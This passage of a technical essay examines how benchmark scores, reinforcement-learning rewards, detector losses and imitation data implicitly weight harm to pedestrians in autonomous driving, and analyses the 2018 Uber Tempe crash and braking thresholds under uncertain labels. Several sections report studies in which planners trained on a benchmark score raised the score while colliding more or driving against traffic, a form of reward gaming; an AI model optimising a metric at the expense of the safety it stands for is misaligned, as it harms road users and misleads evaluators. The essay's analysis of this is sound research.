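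The repair also raised the penalty for hitting a pedestrian from the equivalent of running 1.9 red lights to the equivalent of running 2.5. Researchers still use both sets of values. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores with the multipliers from version 2.0, but also counts collisions separately.

### From ranking device to reward

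The weights in a benchmark score can affect how a car drives, because many researchers now use these scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FocusDrive*, set the reward for each plan equal to its PDMS. *RAF-VLA* (2026) also computes its reward from PDMS, and *NoRD* (2026) includes PDMS in its reward. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, name ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive as other systems trained on PDMS. Qwen-Drive raises the weight for progress from 5 to 6, lowers the weight for time to collision from 5 to 4, and keeps the weight for comfort at 2.

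A benchmark's weights can also spread to systems that don't use the benchmark directly. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a network to predict PDMS and uses the predictions as the reward on a different benchmark, Bench2Drive. This reward raised the driving score there from 40.2 to 51.4. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) sets its own reward weights at 1 each for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, 0.4 each for progress and time to collision, and 0.2 for comfort. The stated basis for these weights is each criterion's relative importance in NAVSIM.

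Other systems optimise the same score by different means. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the benchmark's evaluator to pick good example plans and to train a network that ranks new ones. They point out that this is not reinforcement learning, because the model never explores by trial and error. In *Vault*, Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate whichever of its own plans earned the maximum score. The training method hardly matters for harm weights, since in both cases a plan that hits a pedestrian gets the same collision mark as one that hits a parked car.

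The training method can distort the weights further. FocusDrive and RAF-VLA use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several plans for the same scene and compares their scores:

Advantage = (plan's score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group has two plans, one that hits a pedestrian and scores 0 and a safe one that scores 1. Their advantages are −1 and +1. In another scene, both plans are safe but one makes slightly more progress, so they score 0.93 and 0.95. Their advantages are also −1 and +1, so training favours avoiding a pedestrian and gaining a few metres equally strongly. If one plan hits a pedestrian and the other hits a parked car, both score 0, and training favours neither over the other.

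*NoRD* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The collision score was 91.9 out of 100 with GRPO and 97.6 with Dr. GRPO, while progress was almost the same, at 80.1 and 79.3. *DriveWLA* (2026) compares plans on each part of the NAVSIM score separately, so that a single total doesn't hide the individual parts.

Models trained in the CARLA simulator often learn from rewards that do not distinguish between the types of object a car hits. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards a car for each percentage point of the route it completes. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point from the reward, whatever the car hits, and so does running a red light. *CLEAR* (2026) builds on this reward and also ends the run after a collision. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) likewise ends a run when the car hits a pedestrian, a cyclist, another vehicle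 or static infrastructure.

When a collision ends the run, most of the penalty is the reward that the car can no longer collect. A collision after 10% of the route forfeits 90 points and deducts 1 more, while a collision after 95% forfeits 5 and deducts 1. Before any discounting of future rewards, hitting a pedestrian near the start therefore counts about 15 times as much as hitting one near the destination, a difference nobody would choose on ethical grounds. Discounting reduces the difference because rewards from the distant part of the route then count for less.

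### Whether crude weights matter

Benchmark designers can reasonably reply that the best possible driver hits nothing. Jaeger and colleagues rely on this principle. A car that completes its route without an infraction gets the maximum from both their reward and CARLA's score. A benchmark also has to be simple enough for anyone to reproduce, and an injury model would add disputed assumptions about speed, age and vehicle shape.

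The paper's own results give this some support. On a benchmark of 36 CARLA routes, CaRL had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach, an older planner with a more complicated reward. Its vehicle collision rate was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach. A reward that treats all collisions alike can evidently teach a model to avoid pedestrians, at least in a simulator that supplies their exact positions.

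But CaRL scored 64 out of 100, so it was far from the perfect driver in the argument. An imperfect driver has to trade one risk against another, and then the weights matter. If a car in NAVSIM slows down near a person at the kerb and loses a fifth of its possible progress, its score falls from 1 to 0.92 if nothing else changes. The model cannot reliably predict whether the person will step out, so it learns to do what scores best on average across similar scenes. Slowing down raises the average score only if it reduces the chance of hitting the person by more than 8 percentage points, an added risk that few human drivers would accept to save less than a second.

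PDMS also gives no credit for extra room. A plan that passes 20 centimetres from a standing child scores the same as one that leaves 2 metres, if progress and the other terms are equal. Autoware's hand-written module would keep at least a metre away. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with having a model generate plans with high NAVSIM rewards. The highest-scoring plans tend to lie at the edge of what the rules allow, and without extra safeguards the model produced aggressive plans that broke safety constraints to gain progress.

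Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested more directly what happens when the score becomes the reward. They took a model that imitated human driving and trained it with GRPO on EPDMS, NAVSIM's newer and broader score. On difficult real scenes, progress rose from 0.836 to 0.944, but the no-collision score fell from 0.953 to 0.897, which means at-fault collisions roughly doubled. The overall score also fell, from 0.651 to 0.612, even though the training was meant to raise it.

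Girgis and colleagues attribute the problem to the multiplication, because a plan that breaks any of the main rules scores zero and the model gets no signal about whether it came close or which mistake to fix first. They instead set a target for each rule, such as 99% of plans without an at-fault collision, and let training adjust the weights. The weight on a rule rises while the model misses the target and falls once the model meets it. This version reached a no-collision score of 0.957, still short of the 99% target, and an overall score of 0.774, although progress dropped to 0.796.

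An explicit target, such as "no more than 1% of these test scenes may end in a collision", helps people reviewing harm weights because they can debate whether it is acceptable. The experiment used one target for all collisions. A developer could set a stricter one for pedestrians and cyclists, so that the weight given to harming them is chosen deliberately instead of arising by accident.

Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved NoRD on most of their measures, partly because it started from a lower level. They also showed that training can worsen behaviour that the score leaves out. PDMS gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built pairs of plans with no meaningful difference in score, even though one plan in each pair travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic. In both versions of ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning raised PDMS and lowered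 compliance with the direction of traffic. PDMS also doesn't distinguish hitting a pedestrian from hitting a car, so the reward would not prevent a similar decline in how well a planner separates the two. Researchers would need to count collisions with each class of object before and after training to find out whether this has happened.

A higher score may not mean that the car drives better under other conditions. Zhu and colleagues ran the smaller ReCogDrive model in a simulator with two ways of carrying out its plans. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.218 when a controller tracked each plan with a simple model of the car's motion, but lowered it by 0.236 when the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. For Qwen-Drive, the number of times the car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 without it.

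The defence therefore works for ranking near-perfect systems but not for training imperfect ones. Benchmark designers could fix much of the problem and keep their simple scores by reporting collision counts by object class and impact speed alongside the total.

### Class weights in detectors

Detectors can acquire hidden weights too. A detector learns by minimising a loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. The usual loss for labels is cross-entropy, which equals −log(q) when the model gives the correct label a probability of q. For a real pedestrian, the loss is 0.1 if the model gives the "pedestrian" label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. A class-weighted loss multiplies this value by a number set for the correct class. If that number is 10 for pedestrians and 1 for cars, overlooking one pedestrian adds as much to the loss as overlooking ten cars.

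Engineers often choose these weights to compensate for rare classes. If the training data has 100 cars for every wheelchair user, weighting by inverse frequency makes each wheelchair user count 100 times as much as a car. An equally rare type of trailer would get the same weight. This may help the wheelchair user, but the weight is based on rarity and doesn't account for injury. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) advises against a similar practice in end-to-end driving, which is weighting frames by simple criteria such as class frequency when the data is complex.

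Large weights can also make a detector worse. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), Lin, Goyal and colleagues varied the weight of objects relative to empty background in everyday photographs. Giving objects three times the weight of background raised average precision, a measure that reflects both missed objects and false detections, from 30.2 to 31.1. Giving them 999 times the weight lowered it to 25.1.

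Segmentation models, which label every pixel, can also underweight pedestrians because they occupy few pixels. If the sky fills 30% of an image and a distant pedestrian fills 0.3%, an unweighted loss counts the sky 100 times as much. In 2017, Chen, Gong and Yang proposed an importance-aware loss that groups classes into levels by their importance for safe driving and gives the higher levels more weight. In tests with three existing networks on two street-scene datasets, it improved segmentation of the classes they had marked as important. People still have to assign the classes to levels, but reviewers can inspect those assignments.

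The metric used to choose between finished detectors also assigns weights to object classes. The nuScenes driving benchmark averages precision over ten classes, so traffic cones and barriers each count as much as pedestrians. A detector that gains 5 points on cones and loses 4 on pedestrians raises its average by 0.1, so a team that selects the highest average will prefer it.

Philion, Kar and Fidler suggested a metric in 2020 that weights detection errors by their effect on planning. It runs a planner twice, once with the actual objects and once with those the detector found, and measures how much the planned movement changes. Missing a pedestrian in the car's path changes the plan much more than missing one far behind it. When the researchers showed people scenes on which this metric and standard ones disagreed, people sided with the new metric 79% of the time. Its weakness is that it depends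 on how the planner weighs objects. If the planner treats a cone like a pedestrian, the metric will penalise missing either one equally.

### Accurate probabilities or a weighted loss

A developer who wants the car to take more care around pedestrians can change how the detector learns or how the planner uses its output. The two methods can lead to the same action, but a weighted loss changes the meaning of the detector's probabilities. Suppose objects that look a certain way are pedestrians with a true probability of p, and the loss gives pedestrians a weight of w and everything else a weight of 1. The output q that minimises the average loss is:

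q = w p / (w p + 1 − p)

With a weight of 10, the distortion looks like this:

| True probability of a pedestrian | Detector's output | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9.2 times |
| 10% | 53% | 5.3 times |
| 80% | 98% | 1.2 times |

If the planner multiplies the output by a pedestrian's severity, it counts the extra harm twice. The exaggeration is largest for objects that are almost certainly not people, so lowering the harm weight by a fixed factor can't correct it. The car would either still brake too readily for shadows or give too little weight to harming people it detects clearly.

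The argument for keeping the probability that an object is a pedestrian separate from the harm weight is that a fixed training weight can't reflect how severity changes from moment to moment. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a pedestrian's chance of serious injury more than doubles between 36 and 56 km/h. A planner can look up the injury risk for each path, but a detector trained with a weight of 10 applies that weight at every speed. Separate numbers are also easier to check and change. A reviewer can test calibration by checking whether about 10% of the objects given a 10% probability of being pedestrians really were pedestrians, and a developer can revise the harm weight without retraining the detector. The computer scientist Charles Elkan similarly recommended in 2001 that developers train on the data as it is and account for the consequences of errors when making the decision.

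That advice assumes the detector can learn accurate probabilities for every class. A small network on a car's computer may not have the capacity, and an unweighted loss then favors accuracy on common objects. If the network cannot distinguish a child from a bush, the planner cannot recover the difference. A class weight can push the network to learn it. The developer can then correct the distorted probabilities with p = q / (q + w(1 − q)), where q is the network's output, w is the class weight and p is the corrected probability. Recalibrating on fresh data with realistic class proportions is preferable, because a real network never fits the formula exactly.

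Distorted probabilities are also acceptable when the output feeds one fixed decision, such as whether to trigger an emergency brake. With a weight of 10, braking when the output exceeds 50% is the same as braking when the true probability exceeds 9%, so the weight only moves the decision threshold. The distortion becomes risky when another team feeds the same output to a planner and treats it as a true probability. A monolithic end-to-end network may not produce a probability, in which case developers can set the weight only in the training objective.

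A modular system should use accurate probabilities by default. A team that uses a weighted loss should record the weight next to the detector's output and show that it recalibrated that output.

### Weights copied from human drivers

Models such as FocusDrive and RAF-VLA first learn to imitate recorded plans. Reinforcement learning follows, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. The finished model combines human habits with the benchmark's weights, and a larger penalty keeps it closer to the human habits.

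An imitation loss usually measures the distance between the model's path and the recorded one, and ignores what lies on either side. If a driver passed a pedestrian with 1 metre to spare, a path 90 centimetres further away has the same loss as a path 90 centimetres closer, which leaves a gap of only 10 centimetres. Ang and colleagues note more generally that a path close to the recorded one may still collide, while one further away may be perfectly good. Any special care around pedestrians therefore has to come from the recordings.

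A reviewer can estimate from a driver's habits how heavily the driver weighs injury against delay. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for 100 metres outside a school takes an extra 1.8 seconds. If it prevents an expected harm of 0.000001 serious injuries (an illustrative figure), a driver who slows down is acting as if one serious injury were at least as bad as 1.8 million seconds of delay, and a driver who stays at 50 is acting as if it were less bad. The calculation assumes that both drivers judged the risk correctly, but the second may not have noticed the school. A model trained to imitate drivers cannot distinguish indifference from inattention, so it copies the behaviour that results from either.

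A model trained to imitate drivers may also learn a compromise that none of them chose. If half the drivers slow to 30 km/h and half continue at 50, a model that predicts one speed and minimises the squared error will drive at 40. Xing and colleagues describe the same problem with paths, where averaging several sensible manoeuvres can produce one that makes no sense. Models that generate several candidate plans avoid the averaging, but they need a score to choose between the plans, so the choice again depends on the benchmark.

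Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the style of the expert a model imitates significantly affects how well the model drives. But the model may still collide more often than the expert. Jaeger and colleagues trained a model called PlanT to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that never hit a pedestrian on their benchmark. PlanT had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.07, and its vehicle collision rate was 0.43, compared with 0.18 for PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite had advance information about which hazard each scenario contained, so some of its caution may have been impossible to copy.

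Developers also shape the weights when they clean the data. Dauner and colleagues removed NAVSIM scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 out of 100, often because of labelling errors. The drivers in the remaining training scenes have no at-fault collisions. They also removed scenes that a car could handle well by driving straight ahead at a constant speed. Both filters are sensible for a benchmark, but they leave a model trained by imitation with examples of how much room drivers gave people when nothing went wrong, and no examples of what happened when drivers gave too little.

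Before training a network on human driving, a developer can measure how fast the recorded drivers passed pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars, and how much room they left. If they typically passed cyclists at 0.8 metres where the law requires 1.5, the developer can leave out the closest passes, give more weight to careful drivers or apply a fixed limit to the network's output.

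## Choosing a response when the object's class is uncertain

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from more than 100 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its uncertainty about what she was made the car respond less cautiously.

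### How the labels changed in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software labelled the pedestrian and predicted her path. The software used the label "other" for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
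| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

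The car's software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path only while the object's label stayed the same. When the label changed, the software treated the object as new and, with no earlier positions to compare, usually predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was. If the new label lasted for a moment, the software assigned her the default goal for that label, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to follow the lane. She was walking steadily across the road, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software predicted that she was either standing still or travelling parallel to the car.

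Uber's software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" because it could not determine which way they were likely to go, so it treated them as stationary. Not knowing an object's direction is a poor reason to assume that it isn't moving. The correct label might not have helped much, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross only if it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough to use the person's speed. Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

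The car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian when Uber's software first labelled her a bicycle, which left enough room to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. Uber had designed the software to hold back braking for one second in such an emergency, which it called action suppression. During this pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when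 the pause began.

When the pause ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 63 km/h. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with the faster build-up of braking force that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve for an average adult and an ordinary car, this would have reduced the chance of serious injury from 64% to 22%. The Uber car was an SUV, whose taller front would raise both figures.

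The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies and disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that now kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second pause, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this result doesn't show how the changes would work at the speed of the Tempe crash.

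Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which would have prevented the collision. The simulation gives little evidence about how to handle uncertain labels, because the new software labelled her correctly. Keeping a record of an object's past positions should help even when its label keeps changing, since the woman's positions alone showed that something was crossing the road at walking pace.

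In the original design, the response depended on the object's label, and uncertainty about the label made the system less cautious. Autoware's default clearances have the same weakness, since a pedestrian the software can't identify gets a smaller hard margin than a car.

### The probability at which the car should stop

A better rule compares the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose a needless stop costs B, hitting a person costs H, and the object has a probability p of being a person. If stopping always prevents the collision, carrying on has an expected cost of p × H and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Stopping is better when:

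p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (B + H)

If H is 1,000 and B is 1, the threshold is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should therefore stop for an object with a 99.8% chance of being a carrier bag and a 0.2% chance of being a person.

| Cost of hitting a person, relative to a needless stop | Stop if the probability of a person exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
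| 10,000 | 0.01% |

When there are only two possible labels, a planner that acts on the more probable one uses a threshold of 50%. That threshold is correct only if hitting a person and stopping unnecessarily are equally bad.

The threshold for braking should change with the situation. If the car is so close that braking prevents only half the harm, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. If a motorcyclist is following closely, a needless stop could cause 20 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 2%. A fixed threshold in the perception software can't account for either, because perception doesn't calculate how well the car could stop or who is behind it.

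The same reasoning changes the answer in the crate example, where driving over the crate had an expected harm of 0.002 and braking had 0.004. Suppose the object might instead be a person lying in the road, and running over a person has a severity of 0.9 (an illustrative figure). The expected harm of driving over the object becomes:

p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.002

The expected harm of driving over the object exceeds 0.004 when p is above about 0.22%, so the car should brake even if it is 99.7% sure that the object is a crate. When p is 1%, the expected harm of driving over it is 0.011. A planner that used only the most probable label would still calculate 0.002, less than a fifth of that.

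### Labelling by the cost of a mistake

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, extended the comparison to any number of classes. They worked at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen, and studied segmentation networks for street scenes. Such a network gives each pixel a probability for every class, and a separate rule turns those probabilities into one label. Their rule picks the label with the lowest expected cost:

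Expected cost of label a = sum over all classes k of c(a, k) × p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability that the pixel belongs to class k, and c(a, k) is the penalty for labelling it a when it belongs to k. Suppose a pixel has a 98% chance of being road and a 2% chance of being part of a person. If the penalty is 1,000 for mistaking a person for road and 1 for mistaking road for a person, the expected penalty is 20 for the label "road" and 0.98 for "person", so the rule gives the label "person".

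The researchers applied three sets of penalties for mistakes to the output of the same trained network. One set penalized every mistake equally, which amounts to choosing the most probable label. An "altruistic" set gave the highest penalty, up to 1,000, to overlooking people. An "egoistic" set reflected only the passenger's interests, so it penalized overlooking something solid, such as a building, far more than overlooking a person. The table converts the results for the road in front of the car into errors per 100 pixels that really showed a person.

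| Costs | Person pixels missed | Other pixels wrongly labelled "person" |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equal | 5.0 | 11 |
| People first | 0.2 | 143 |
| Passenger first | 29.9 | 5 |

Giving people priority reduced the number of missed person pixels by a factor of 26 and increased the number of false ones by a factor of 13, with no change to the network. A developer could therefore make a car's perception system miss 30% of person pixels by editing the table of penalties for each kind of error, and a reviewer who tested only the network would not notice.

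In an earlier experiment, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, corrected for rarity instead of harm. They divided each class's probability by how often that class appeared at that position in the training images, which raised the scores of rare classes. On 200 test images, the share of people the network missed completely fell from 36% to 17%. But the average share of correct pixels in the regions it labelled "person" (their precision) fell from 61.1% to 37.4%. The images contained 368 separate person regions, while the most probable labels produced 289 and the corrected labels produced 857. The correction also raised the scores of information signs, because they were rare too.

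Counting pixels and regions may overstate how much the false alarms matter for driving. In the earlier experiment, the two rules disagreed mostly at the edges of objects, where the corrected labels made people look larger. A pedestrian outline that is a few pixels too wide hardly affects a car's path. But both experiments also produced many labels for people where there were none, and a false person in an empty stretch of road could make the car stop. Neither experiment connected the labels to a planner, so they don't show how many needless stops would result.

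Chan and colleagues argued that every rule, including the standard one that engineers tend to regard as neutral, assigns weights to the different classification errors. They did not recommend a particular set of weights. They considered what would happen if developers took the German commission's priority for people literally and never allowed the software to mistake a person for anything else. In the threshold formula, this makes H infinite and the threshold zero, so the car would stop for everything.

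Cost-weighted labelling still gives the planner a single label for each object. If an object with a 0.2% chance of being a person and one with a 99% chance are both labelled "person", the planner can't distinguish them. Passing the probabilities to the planner avoids this.

### What false alarms cost

A needless stop can injure people. The clearest evidence comes from investigations by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which examined 7,632 reports of hard braking by robotaxis from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and found 10 crashes and 4 injuries. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers all 1,194 of its vehicles. It describes cars that braked unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind, because the software mispredicted that road user's path, sensed it less accurately at close range or reacted wrongly to something ahead. Using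 data it had selected itself, Cruise told the regulator that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did.

The Cruise figures allow a rough check on the threshold. Four injuries in 7,632 hard-braking events is about one in 1,900. If hitting a pedestrian almost always injures them, braking leads to fewer injuries than carrying on once the probability of a person exceeds about 0.05%, which is close to the 0.1% in the example. The estimate is crude, because some of the braking may have been justified and the injuries probably differed in severity. It is also an average, and the risk is much higher when another vehicle is following closely.

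Hard braking may injure the vulnerable road users the car is supposed to protect. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links hard braking by Zoox robotaxis to four collisions, all involving a vulnerable road user and three causing injuries. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the cars could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind. The planner therefore has to include in B the risk to a motorcyclist behind the car, with the same harm weight as for a vulnerable road user in front.

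Uber's test cars had a similar history before the Tempe crash. Of 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB did not establish whether needless braking had caused them. Cruise and Zoox did not attribute the problems behind their recalls to uncertain labels either. The recalls show the harm a false alarm can cause, but not how often doubt about an object's class leads to one.

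Many false alarms do no physical harm. NHTSA recorded 25,900 incidents of sudden braking, known to drivers as phantom braking, in Teslas with adaptive cruise control. It listed no crashes or injuries and closed the investigation without requiring anything from the company. However, these cars had drivers who could press the accelerator, and a driverless taxi has no driver to do this. Phantom braking may also affect safety indirectly if drivers stop trusting the system and turn it off.

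A car that stops and stays there creates a different problem. IndustryWeek's *US Probing GM's Autonomous Driving Unit After Incidents* reported that the regulator was concerned that immobilised Cruise cars could strand passengers in unsafe places and push other drivers into the oncoming lane. The investigation found no crashes linked to inappropriate stops, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

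The safety of stopping also depends on where the car stops. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Mislabelled double-parked vehicles were one cause. Zoox knew of no collisions caused by these stops, but a planner that treats stopping as risk-free would not search for a safer place to stop.

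### Checking very small probabilities

A threshold of 0.1% is useful only if the detector's small probabilities are accurate, and that is hard to check. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 objects that the detector gave a 0.1% chance of being a person. If the detector is well calibrated, about 10 of them should be people, but chance alone could make the number 4 or 17. Someone would also have to label all 10,000 correctly, because a few mistakes would spoil the result.

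Underestimating or overestimating the probability that an object is a person has serious consequences. Suppose a car stops when its detector puts that probability above 0.1%. If the detector reports 0.01% when the true figure is 0.5%, the car will drive on when it should stop. If the car passes 2,000 harmless objects an hour and the detector wrongly puts 1% of them above the threshold, the car will make 20 needless stops an hour. A detector that is well calibrated on average can still make these errors, because its estimates may be wrong at dusk or for people lying down.

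One solution is to group small probabilities into ranges that the developer can check. If 0.3% of objects rated less than 1% likely to be people turn out to be people, the planner can use 0.3% for every object in that range. This avoids relying on an unverified distinction between 0.01% and 0.5%. But if the car stops for anything at least 0.1% likely to be a person, it would stop for every object in the range, so this works only if the car has options between carrying on and stopping.

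### Slowing down and gathering evidence

Slowing down slightly carries a much smaller penalty than stopping and prevents much of the harm. It gives the sensors more time, shortens the stopping distance and makes any collision less severe. Suppose that slowing down slightly has a penalty of 0.1 and reduces the penalty for a possible collision from 1,000 to 100, while stopping has a penalty of 1 and prevents the collision. For simplicity, assume that the penalty for slowing down or stopping applies whether or not anyone is there.

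| Probability of a person | Carry on | Ease off | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 5.1 | 1 |

Easing off is the best choice when the probability is between about 0.01% and 0.9%. At 0.1%, where carrying on and stopping are equally good, easing off has a fifth of the expected harm of either. Having this third option also makes small errors in the probability matter less. If a detector reports 0.05% instead of 0.5%, a car that can only carry on or stop will carry on when it should stop, but a car that can also ease off will do so in either case.

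*SUPER-AD* (2025), an end-to-end planner, turns class probabilities into a map of how safe each spot is to drive on, and rates each path by its least safe spot. As uncertainty about the class rises, a spot's score moves towards 0.5, halfway between safe and unsafe. This greatly reduced failures such as driving off the road. But a score of 0.5 gives equal weight to wrongly judging a spot safe and wrongly judging it unsafe. If the object might be a person, the score should be much closer to unsafe.

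A car can also try to find out what the object is. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) separates doubt about what an object is from doubt about its location and size. When its system is unsure what an object is, it can query a larger model in the cloud, though it avoids this if the answer wouldn't change the plan. Doubt about location and size directly affects the calculation of collision risk. However, identity also affects risk, because it determines how bad a collision would be. A car at 70 km/h travels almost 20 metres each second it waits for an answer. Uber's one-second pause was also meant to give the software time to check the hazard, but it was dangerous because the car didn't brake during that second. A car can instead start slowing down while it checks, and speed up again if the object turns out to be a bag.

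A car can detect that something is in its way without classifying it. Autoware's emergency braking works from unlabelled lidar points, and in Tempe a system that tracked only positions and speeds could have recognised that an object was moving into the car's path. This kind of detection protects people whom the classifier has never learned to recognise. However, it doesn't show how bad a collision would be, and the car may still hit an object it has detected if its software underestimates the damage. In the Phoenix alley, Waymo's software had detected the utility pole but gave it a low damage score. A safer default is to give an unidentified object the highest severity that its size and movement make plausible, and to lower it only on good evidence. A person-sized object moving at walking pace would then be treated as a person even if the software kept changing its label.

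### Planning for several possible labels

A planner can consider all the plausible labels for an object instead of choosing one. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025) describes a robot that keeps a probability for each possible class of every object. Each class has its own unsafe zone, so the robot might have to stay further from an object if it is a person than if it is a box. To calculate the chance that a path is safe, the robot has to consider every combination of labels and weight each by its probability. This is the most direct way to account for uncertain classes, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching almost 10 million for ten objects with five possible labels each.

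Conformal prediction is a simpler alternative. It uses examples with known answers to build a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, and it doesn't require the detector's own probabilities to be accurate. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to a ground robot that maps its surroundings as a grid. They ran the mapping software in 50 simulated environments and recorded the worst error in each, defined as 1 minus the lowest probability the software gave to a correct label. They then set a cut-off high enough to cover a chosen share of those errors, such as 90%.

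If the cut-off were 0.97, the robot would keep every label with a probability of at least 3%. A grid cell rated 85% tree, 10% person and 5% free space would keep all three labels. The robot plans for the remaining label that requires the most room. In the simulations, it had to stay 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees. If these distances leave no path to the goal, it moves to get a better view of the uncertain cells and tries again.

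The researchers compared this planner with two others in 61 new environments. One used only the most probable label, and the other added labels, from most to least probable, until their stated probabilities totaled 90%.

| Planner | Reached the goal at a safe distance | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Labels adding up to 90% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Conformal prediction, 90% target | 96.7% | 71.7 m |

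Most failures by the other planners happened when trees partly hid an object. In one case, the software labelled a half-hidden person as a tree, so a planner using that label passed too close. The conformal set for the same cell contained "tree", "person" and "free space", and the robot kept its distance. Paths planned with the conformal sets were 47% longer on average than those based on the most probable label. The comparison with the second planner is slightly unfair, because that planner was designed to get each cell right with 90% probability, while the conformal method was designed to get every cell on the map right in 90% of environments.

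A 90% target is also far too weak for a car on a public road. In its basic form, the method needs at least 999 labelled environments for a 99.9% target. The guarantee holds only if new environments resemble those used for calibration. When Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the lighting to dawn and dusk and scattered the trees randomly, the share of runs in which the sets always contained the correct labels fell from 90% to 80%. The robot still completed 93% of its missions safely. The guarantee also counts every wrong label equally, so mislabelled people could account for all of the failures. Calibrating separately on people would fix this. The simulated robot moved at no more than 1 metre per second among stationary objects, so the tests left out much of what makes traffic difficult.

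Other researchers use conformal prediction to estimate where an obstacle will be rather than what it is. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) enlarges the area a robot must avoid around each moving obstacle by a margin based on earlier prediction errors. *CoCoNav* (2026), a system for robots in crowds, updates its margins while the robot is moving, because standard calibration can't adjust to errors that change over time. Such updates are harder for class labels, because a robot can measure its error in predicting a person's movement once the person has moved, but it may never find out whether an object it passed was a person or a bag.

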